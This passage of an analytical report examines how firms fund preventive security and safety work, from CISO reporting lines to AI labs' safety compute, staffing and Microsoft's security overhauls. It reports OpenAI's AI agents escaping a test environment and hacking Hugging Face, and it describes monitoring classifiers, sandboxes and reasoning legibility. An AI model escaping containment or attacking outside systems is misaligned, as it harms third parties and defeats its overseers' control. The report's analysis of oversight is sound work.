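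The main weakness of this evidence is hindsight. Investigators start from an accident and look for warnings that people ignored, but rarely look at organisations that tolerated similar warnings and came to no harm. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, but this can show only that the theory is coherent, not that most companies drift. Shortcuts are also not always a sign of danger. Rasmussen points out that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can hold a kind of strike by following them exactly.

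Rasmussen thought that widening a safety margin would often fail because people would adapt to it and use it up. Safety campaigns work only while they continue. He thought it more promising to show people where the limits are and let them practise working near those limits. Microsoft's bug bar does part of this, but only for the kinds of flaws already on its scale.

### Reporting lines

A company could resist these pressures by giving someone the authority to insist on preventive work, but that person often reports to an executive whose main job is to deliver something else. IANS Research (2026) and Artico Search surveyed 662 chief information security officers (CISOs) between April and November 2025 and found that 64% reported to IT leaders, typically the chief information officer or chief technology officer. Only 11% reported to the chief executive, according to CSO Online's *It's time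 to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026).

These figures have changed little. The share of CISOs reporting to a technical executive was 66% in 2020 and 69% in 2021, according to IANS Research's *Who Should the CISO Report To?* (2021). Job titles have changed more, with the share of CISOs at large companies who hold executive-level titles rising from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. CISOs with these titles are more likely to report outside IT, but many still report within it.

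Critics of having the CISO report to the CIO see a conflict of interest. A CIO's performance often depends on keeping systems running and costs down, while a CISO may need to shut a system down to patch it or ask for more money. Brian Levine, a consultant and former prosecutor, told CSO Online that it was like having a fire marshal report to someone "whose bonus depends on cutting the number of sprinklers". By the logic of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a CIO measured on uptime and savings has a reason to give security less attention.

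Changing whom the CISO reports to could also do harm. Flavio Villanustre, the CISO of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, warned that reporting to the finance chief or general counsel could weaken cooperation with IT, on which the CISO's work depends. Aaron Painter, who runs a security company, thought the reporting line mattered less than whether executives consult the CISO early and listen. A CISO who reports to the chief executive but hears about products only a week before launch may have less influence than one who works closely with a sympathetic CIO.

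The research is inconclusive. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise. This suggests that executives' understanding of IT matters, but it is a correlation and is not direct evidence about reporting lines. Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, found that at companies that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014, CISOs in newly created posts tended to report to the chief executive, while replacements tended to report to the CIO. Perhaps executives lose interest in security once they have appointed someone to handle it, though companies that created the post earlier may have been organised differently.

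Cause and effect are also hard to separate. IANS Research's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) explains that whether a CISO reports to the chief executive depends partly on how critical the company considers security. A company that considers security critical would probably invest more in it under any organisation chart, so copying its chart might achieve little.

A CISO with authority also needs enough time and staff to use it. In the 2026 survey, 52% said their responsibilities were no longer fully manageable. TechRadar's *CISOs are becoming ever more powerful at work* reports that 28% called the role no longer manageable at all and that 53% had taken on more responsibilities in the past year. The CISOs also warned that the imbalance delays long-term projects and leaves their teams reacting to events, which is how Repenning and Sterman's trap begins.

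### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who do preventive work may also need to report problems, including to people outside the company. OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact. The researchers were also worried that some new model designs would write out less of their reasoning. Current models write out much of it as text, which people can check for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni helped write a proposal for AI companies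 to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read.

The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation and suspected the three researchers of passing secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him.

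OpenAI said the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what they had described in public and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni said he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed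 an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. The timing and the lack of a written explanation favour the researchers, as does OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak that he disputes. In OpenAI's favour, the company had itself invited METR in. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI also cancelled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns at about the time the dismissals became public. The cancelled launch is only weak evidence about the dismissals, because a company can take safety seriously in one decision and retaliate in another.

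In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its commitment to bring in outside safety assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk to outside experts. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that publishing clear rules for contact with outsiders would be a better test.

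The dispute is partly a conflict between security and safety. Keeping model designs secret is security work, since competitors and foreign governments would like to steal them. But whether people can read a model's reasoning depends on its design, so an outside safety researcher may need some of the information the company most wants to protect. Anthropic, which faces the same conflict, agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them.

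The dismissals could reduce safety work even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak said his former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear is plausible, because researchers who do not know what the company permits may avoid conversations it would have allowed.

### Where prevention keeps its priority

Some organisations sustain preventive work for decades. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control centres and naval aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. The researchers describe staff who report small errors, train constantly and can halt an operation regardless of rank. But they chose organisations with good records, so they cannot be sure that these habits explain the records. Carrier crews also need little persuading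 that prevention matters, because a mistake on the flight deck can kill them within minutes.

Du Pont and a refinery in Lima, Ohio, are more useful comparisons for a software company, because both had fallen into the capability trap and got out. Du Pont's maintenance team built a role-playing game in which employees ran an imaginary plant. Players who skipped maintenance saved money at first, then saw in a few hours the deterioration that normally took years. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants without it they rose by 7%. Better-run plants may have adopted it sooner, which would exaggerate the effect.

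At BP's Lima refinery, an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer introduced the programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers who had played the game expected this and did not cancel the programme. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years but believed they had no time.

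Both companies kept the savings themselves and could see results quickly, since Lima's pumps had been failing nearly twice a day. Security teams often lack both advantages. A company with a 5% chance of a serious breach each year would wait an average of 20 years for one, so if it halved that chance, its own record would take decades to show the improvement.

Customers can give faster feedback when security helps to sell the product. Suppose a bank will sign a $5 million contract with a cloud provider only if an independent auditor finds no serious flaws. An engineer who fixes the last flaw has helped to win $5 million, and managers can see that contribution as easily as a new feature. Companies are dividing on this point, according to Steve Martano of Artico Search, who said in a comment published by IANS Research that they increasingly treat security either as important enough for a senior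 executive or as a back-office function. But customers can reward only what they or their auditors can check, so a provider may neglect the rest.

Basic security can meet these conditions fairly well, because companies can measure it and customers can ask for the results. AI developers can similarly learn from small failures, such as an agent that tries to leave its sandbox. But they have no past cases of the worst failures they hope to prevent, and those failures would mostly harm people outside the company.

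Success can also undermine prevention. A member of Du Pont's team predicted that once problems became rare, the company would move people to other work and the problems would return. Company-wide cost cuts then shrank the workforce and limited the programme's expansion, and the manager who had led it took early retirement.

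## How much AI companies spend on safety and security

No frontier AI developer appears to publish a full safety budget. The most likely place to find one is the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, and Anthropic made such a filing in 2026. Reuters read a draft and found no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic said in the draft that the returns on its safety work were unclear and that this work competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. OpenAI has filed only confidentially. Estimates therefore have to rely on indirect measures, each covering a different part of the work.

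### Computing power

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which published statistics about its own research in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that its AI model, Claude, carried out itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

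One week is a small sample, because a single large training run can greatly change the share of computing power that goes to safety. Suppose safety experiments use 60 units every week. In a week when capability research uses 940 units, safety gets 6% of the total. If a large training run raises capability research to 1,940 units the next week, safety's share falls to 3%.

The public version of Anthropic's filing allows a rough estimate in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Six percent of that would be about $356 million for safety. The true amount could be much lower, because some of the $5.93 billion, such as employees' everyday use of Claude, may not count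 as AI research. If only half of it did, safety would have received about $178 million. Neither safety estimate includes salaries.

The higher estimate is 2.2% of Anthropic's revenue for those six months, about three times the 0.69% of revenue that companies in the 2025 IANS survey spent on security. But it is only 4% of Anthropic's computing bill, while security made up 10.9% of the surveyed companies' IT spending. Anthropic's percentage is higher in the first comparison and lower in the second because it spends more than half its revenue on computing, a far larger share than an ordinary company spends on IT.

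More safety research would have to take computing power from something else, since Anthropic says its customers already want more than it can supply. By the same estimates, doubling the safety share would take about 15% of the computing power Anthropic uses to serve paying customers, or about 6% of what it devotes to other research, training and internal use.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of whether to take computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time before each capability arrives but prolongs exposure to the risks of each existing level of capability. It also delays better services for customers. It makes more sense to take the computing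 power from customers if those services would be much better, and to draw on capability research too if they would be only somewhat better.

In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These results depend on an assumption about how much risk each unit of safety research removes, which nobody has measured for real systems. The model is therefore more useful for comparing the two sources than for predicting the benefit.

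### Two different figures of 20% at OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave the team the promised resources and disbanded it within a year, after both of its leaders had resigned.

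Even if OpenAI had fulfilled its pledge, the promised computing power would have become a small part of the company's total, because the pledge covered only what the company had in 2023. If a developer with 100 units of computing power promises 20 of them to safety and later grows to 1,000 units, the promised share falls from 20% to 2%. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the pledge with another fixed share.

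A second figure of 20% dates from August 2026, when OpenAI described new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of models that use tools, such as a program that runs code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that small classifiers examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

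OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used for the activity being monitored. As Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out, that is not 20% of the company's chips, budget or researchers. If the monitored activity used 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would require another 6%, and if it used 5%, another 1%.

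Measuring spending by computing power also leaves out some large costs. OpenAI said that its stricter security standards had required substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has listed costly choices such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Most of the cost of such choices is lost revenue, which would not appear in a safety budget. Companies can also have commercial or political reasons for these choices, so it is hard to say how much of the cost to count as safety spending.

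The estimate should exclude philanthropy by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation has committed $25 billion to philanthropy and pledged to grant $1 billion within a year. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the money will support health research and help reduce AI's effects on jobs and mental health. Some of this spending may reduce harm from AI, but it does not pay OpenAI's engineers to test or monitor models.

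### Staff

About 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, worked full time on safety in early 2026. This estimate comes from a Bloomberg column, Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The companies declined to give Olson their own numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

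The column, which also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, defines safety staff broadly, including people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure, or stop them from sending users into psychosis. The 3.4% therefore includes some security work.

Glass.ai's method can overcount or undercount safety staff. It included "fellows" on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, which are rewards that companies offer outsiders for finding flaws, though neither group is permanent staff. But it probably missed employees whose profiles do not describe their work, since many engineers at these companies have the title "member of technical staff". Glass.ai tried to include such people, but the title alone does not show whether someone works on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low,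 though none supplied a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number who work on reducing risks.

Some independent evidence supports Anthropic's complaint. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on its security team until 2022, said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that the team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen members and planned to double soon. If it did, security staff could have made up around half of the 119, leaving only a few dozen people for alignment, testing and safeguards. That seems low for a company that publishes so much on those subjects. By September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

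Safety staff would be a small minority even if Glass.ai had greatly undercounted them. Their true share at the four companies would be about 7% if it found only half of them, and about 10% if it found a third.

Counting safety staff by job title can also mislead, even with a complete list of titles. In 2026, OpenAI advertised for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" to explain the company's safety efforts to the public, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. A search for "safety" would find this job, although its work would not make a model safer. Counting by team name can mislead too, because a reorganisation could change the count sharply even if everyone kept doing the same work. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had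 dissolved its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said that the work continued under its head of safety.

### Job adverts

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the nonprofit Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the openings that AI companies advertised in early March 2026. They did not count safety or security jobs separately, but they found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

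OpenAI's 21 job openings in chip development made up 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings. Roughly 200 of these would have been in sales and 50 in research. Safety jobs could be listed under research, engineering or policy, so there could have been more or fewer than 50 of them.

The share of openings that are in research can also fall when a company is looking for about as many researchers as before. A company that once advertised 250 jobs, 20% of them in research, was looking for 50 researchers. If it now advertises 700 jobs, 7% of them in research, it is looking for 49. The share has fallen because the company has begun to hire many more salespeople. Even the number of openings is only a rough guide to how a company will grow, because one advert can lead to ten hires or none.

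### Publications

The companies rank differently by published safety research than by reputation. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to safety's share of each company's research over time. The share fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three, while it rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

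It is hard to tell much from a title about the work behind it, and the study counts a post that took two people a week as much as a project that took 20 people a year. Rounding adds another error. If the language model gives each of five titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the study counts none of them, although two of the five probably are. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post in an average year would change that year's share by 17 percentage points.

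A more serious problem is that companies choose what to publish. Suppose a developer has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects. It publishes half of the safety projects but only a tenth of the capability projects, because the rest would help its competitors. Outsiders see ten safety papers and eight capability papers, so safety appears to be 56% of the company's research when it is 20%. A commenter on a reposted version of Finke's study made this objection. The commenter added that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

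Another commenter noticed that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the study had not searched. Finke agreed to add them in a later version, and also suggested that the fall at Anthropic might mean only that its product teams had begun to publish more. The apparent decline is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic reduced its safety work.

### How the definition changes the share

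Khlaaf's complaint that developers confuse alignment with safety has large consequences for these estimates, because a developer can count alignment training as either safety work or product work. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing power for research in a year:

- 60 units for safety tests and for studying how its models work
- 40 units for monitoring
- 150 units for alignment training
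- 750 units for making its models more capable

Its safety share depends mostly on where it puts the alignment training.

| How the developer counts alignment training | Safety work | Share of research |
|---|---|---|
| All as product work | 100 units | 10% |
| Half as safety, half as product work | 175 units | 17.5% |
| All as safety | 250 units | 25% |

A critic and the company could correctly report opposite trends in safety's share if they use different definitions. If the developer doubles its alignment training to 300 units the next year and changes nothing else, its total rises to 1,150 units. Safety's share then falls from 10% to 8.7% under the narrow definition but rises from 25% to 34.8% under the broad one.

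Anthropic's rule is closer to the narrow definition. If another 10% of its research computing in that July week advanced safety and capability equally, counting it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 16%. Outsiders don't know how much work fell into that category, so they cannot tell how far counting it would raise the 6%.

People who want to slow AI development have a reason to prefer a narrow definition of safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a standard for which work a limit on capability research should cover. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit, because companies would have an incentive to relabel their capability research. A definition designed this way will tend to undercount safety work, so it suits a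 legal limit better than a comparison of companies' efforts.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies record every use of computing power and publish the totals by purpose. In their example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. They argue that audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%. But the error would be as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported, so auditors would need much more precise records to check a figure like Anthropic's.

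### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and remove its safety training. Ladish's research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, for a few hundred dollars. Protecting the weights is ordinary security work, but safety depends on it because many of a developer's other precautions stop working once someone else has the model.

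RAND researchers have defined five levels of security for model weights, which Ladish summarised roughly as follows.

| Level | Attacks that a company can withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Random attempts by individuals |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware and mass phishing |
| 3 | Attacks by fairly well-resourced groups that do not work for a state |
| 4 | Most moderately resourced attacks by states |
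| 5 | Determined attacks by the most capable states |

Ladish's "informed guess" in early 2024 was that most AI developers were between levels 2 and 3. Attackers do not always need advanced tools to breach a company at that level. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into the chip maker Nvidia by deceiving people, then moved through its network and stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. States can do much more, and Chinese attackers stole plans for the American F-35 fighter partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on it. Frontier AI developers also depend on many outside suppliers.

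Ladish argued that companies have enough incentive to reach level 3 and perhaps level 4, because the weights are valuable property. Level 5 is much harder. According to RAND's work, the necessary research might take five years, and Ladish guessed that the security could cost a third of an AI company's total budget. A company that paid this would fall behind competitors that did not. Much of the benefit would also go to others, because a stolen model could harm people anywhere. The best amount for the company to spend is therefore again lower than the best amount for society, and the potential harm to outsiders is much larger than in most data breaches.

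The cost estimate is the weakest part of the argument, and Ladish acknowledged that it was not well calibrated. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. A third of that would be $5.7 billion, nearly as much as the company spent on computing for training, research and internal use. But AI companies were much smaller when Ladish spoke, and the cost of designing secure hardware and software does not grow in proportion to revenue. A large company might now be able to reach level 5 for a much smaller share of its budget.

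Ladish was also more hopeful about this problem than about alignment, because engineers already know how to secure many of the parts. He favoured a partnership with government, which has expertise that companies lack and could share the cost.

Developers have since strengthened their security, but none has publicly shown that it has reached level 4. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy requires protection against insiders and includes level 4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic does not commit in the policy to meeting those recommendations if other companies do not. The company told investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly and reduced standing access rights after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked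 Hugging Face in July 2026. The escape suggests that OpenAI's earlier defences had gaps that a skilled human attacker might also have used.

The lack of a publicly known theft is not very reassuring. Leaked American intelligence records list many targets whose compromise never became public. Ladish inferred from this that victims fail to detect most attacks by states, and expected that states had already stolen important secrets from AI companies.

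### What the effort achieves

Spending and staff numbers measure what goes into safety work. Some of the best public evidence about its results comes from METR, which has reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

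In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a news report on Webull. The company did so partly because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about how its models behave.

METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

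This is a poor result for a company that may spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computing for safety research. If the models' limited capability is the main protection, the risk will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. But METR's review does not show that the spending achieved nothing. Some of it pays for research on future models, and much of the problem was that Anthropic could not demonstrate how well its safeguards worked.

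Anthropic's monitoring statistics have the same limitation. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and an automated check screened each action before an agent carried it out. The check blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion actions that month, or about one in 47,000. These figures show that the check was active, but not how many harmful actions it missed. Anthropic could estimate that number by having testers plant known harmful actions among the agents' ordinary work and counting how many the check catches.

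## What companies changed after serious failures

A company can quickly move engineers to preventive work after a serious failure. Microsoft did so in 2002, after computer worms spread through its products, and again from 2023, after foreign hackers read its customers' and executives' email. OpenAI did so in 2026, after its AI agents attacked another company. These shifts were much larger than the yearly budget changes that surveys record.

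| | Microsoft, 2002 | Microsoft, 2023–2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Code Red and Nimda worms | Hackers' access to government and executive email | AI agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Earlier warnings | Criticism of its web server's security | An employee's reports of a login weakness | Staff complaints about lax security |
| People moved | About 8,500 for ten weeks | Equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months | A quarter of production engineers, for an undisclosed period |
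| Work stopped | New Windows development | No general halt | Some training and testing, twice |
| Pay | Not a main part of the response | Security in performance reviews and executive bonuses | No announced change for staff |
| Authority | Security reviews that can delay a release | Deputy CISOs across the company | Alerts that can stop training, and outside assessors |
| Measured results | Fewer serious flaws in later products | Wider use of basic protections | Better behaviour in tests, but another escape |
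| Duration | Rules still in use, separate group closed in 2014 | Still running in July 2026 | Still running in November 2026 |

### The halt in Windows development

In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 350,000 web servers running Microsoft's software in less than 14 hours. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited about a month earlier, but many customers had not installed it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. The research firm Gartner then advised businesses hit by both worms to consider other companies' web servers, so Microsoft stood to lose sales.

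On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo about what he called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that when Microsoft had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The company then stopped new work on Windows, and about 8,500 engineers took security training and searched the existing code for flaws. Gates later said this took ten weeks.

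That was roughly 1,600 person-years of work, or 3% of what Microsoft's approximately 50,000 employees did in a year. But nearly all of it came from the Windows team, for which it amounted to a fifth of a year's development.

Later versions of Windows had fewer serious flaws. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped lead the work at Microsoft, compared Windows Server 2003, the first server version released after the halt, with Windows 2000. Over equal periods after release, Microsoft issued 24 bulletins about critical or important flaws in the newer version and 62 about the older one. The company later counted 66 flaws in the first year of Windows Vista, compared with 119 for Windows XP.

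These are Microsoft's own counts, and they depend on how hard people look for flaws. Outside researchers were probably looking harder in 2003 than in 2000, which would have raised the count for the newer version, so the fall is fairly good evidence that the code had improved.

The review still missed important flaws, including one that the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003. The flaw existed in both Windows Server 2003 and older versions of Windows. Blaster infected many computers running the older versions, but a protection that Microsoft's compiler had added kept it from taking over the new server version. This fits Anderson's argument that a better compiler may achieve more than extra hours of testing.

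The halt was temporary, but in 2004 Microsoft made many of the methods used during it compulsory through the Security Development Lifecycle, whose reviews can delay a release. In 2014, Microsoft closed its separate Trustworthy Computing group and moved the work to other divisions, but it kept the development rules.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Those rules dealt mainly with flaws in the software Microsoft wrote. By 2023, the company also ran email and other services for many customers, and its next major failure began with a key it had not replaced.

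That spring, hackers whom the US government linked to China obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to confirm that people had logged in. They read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The State Department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft.

In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts set up by the US government, reported that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. The company had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after this process contributed to a major outage. It had not yet automated the work, so the old key remained a security risk.

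The Board thought Microsoft had drifted from the priorities in Gates's memo. It recommended that the company's leaders consider delaying new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, five months before the Board's report. In January 2024, it disclosed that Russian hackers had read some of its executives' email after getting in through an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. Microsoft expanded the initiative in May, after this second intrusion and the Board's criticism, so it is hard to separate the effect of the original failure from the effect of later pressure.

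According to a June 2024 ProPublica investigation, Microsoft employee Andrew Harris discovered a different weakness in 2016 and warned the company about it. A hacker who controlled a customer's login server could impersonate that customer's employees in cloud services. Microsoft's security response staff argued that this did not cross a "security boundary", because the hacker would already need control of the server. Harris said that a product manager also worried about losing government business if the company publicised the problem.

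Harris left in 2020. Within months, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had used the weakness after entering government networks through software from another company, SolarWinds. ProPublica relied heavily on Harris's account, and Microsoft told the publication that protecting customers was always the company's highest priority. The weakness did not cause the 2023 intrusion, but the dispute shows that fixed rules about which flaws to fix can exclude a serious one.

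#### How much work it took

In its April 2025 progress report, Microsoft said the initiative had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 engineer-years, or 19 times the work in the 2002 halt. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in June 2024, including about 81,000 in product research and development. The initiative therefore took as much work as 14% of all employees could do in a year. If all the engineers came from product research and development, it took 42% of that group's time for 11 months.

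The period is not entirely clear. Microsoft had already cited 34,000 engineers in September 2024, which suggests the 11 months began with the launch in November 2023. If it instead spread the same work over the 17 months to April 2025, the average would be 22,000 engineers, or 27% of the research and development staff.

At $200,000 per engineer-year, the initiative would have cost about $6.2 billion, or 2.5% of Microsoft's revenue in its 2024 financial year. The average company in the 2025 IANS survey spent 0.69% of revenue on its entire security budget. Even if Microsoft overstated the work by a factor of two, the cost would still be exceptionally high, at about 1.3% of revenue.

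Microsoft has not explained how it counted the hours, and some of this work would probably have happened anyway. For example, the company removed 6.3 million unused or outdated tenants, which are separate customer or test environments in its cloud. Removing them leaves attackers fewer ways in, but it can also save money and make the cloud easier to run, so engineers could reasonably count the project as security work, maintenance or cost-cutting.

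#### Pay, authority and features

In May 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security over other priorities, even if that sometimes delayed new features. Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review and based a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses on it. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus that year because of the security failures and received about $5.2 million, roughly half what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose to $79 million, mostly because of shares.

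Microsoft also gave more people responsibility for security. By April 2025, it had 14 deputy CISOs, and each had listed and ranked the main risks in their part of the company. This made it harder for a division to leave its security problems to the central team, although listing risks does not guarantee that anyone has time to reduce them.

Microsoft did not call a general halt like the one in 2002. Later in May 2024, it announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saved screenshots for the user to search. Security researchers showed that an intruder could easily read the saved data. Microsoft then postponed the release and redesigned the feature, which suggests that its priorities had changed enough for it to delay a product, but not enough for it to catch the problem before the announcement.

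#### Results

Many of the reported results are improvements in basic security. In July 2026, Microsoft said it had removed public access to more than 732,000 resources, such as databases and storage, shut down 1.4 million unused apps, and fixed more than 550,000 critical or high-risk flaws in open-source software. By September 2024, the company had moved the keys that sign login tokens into special hardware and begun replacing them automatically, which directly addressed one cause of the 2023 intrusion.

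Microsoft supplies all these figures, and most of them count completed work. The count of 550,000 fixed flaws, for example, doesn't show how many remain. A more useful figure is the share of cloud flaws that Microsoft fixed within its shortened deadlines, which was 73% in April 2025. The July 2026 announcement gives no newer figure. In April 2025, Microsoft also considered five of the initiative's 28 objectives nearly complete and reported significant progress on another 11.

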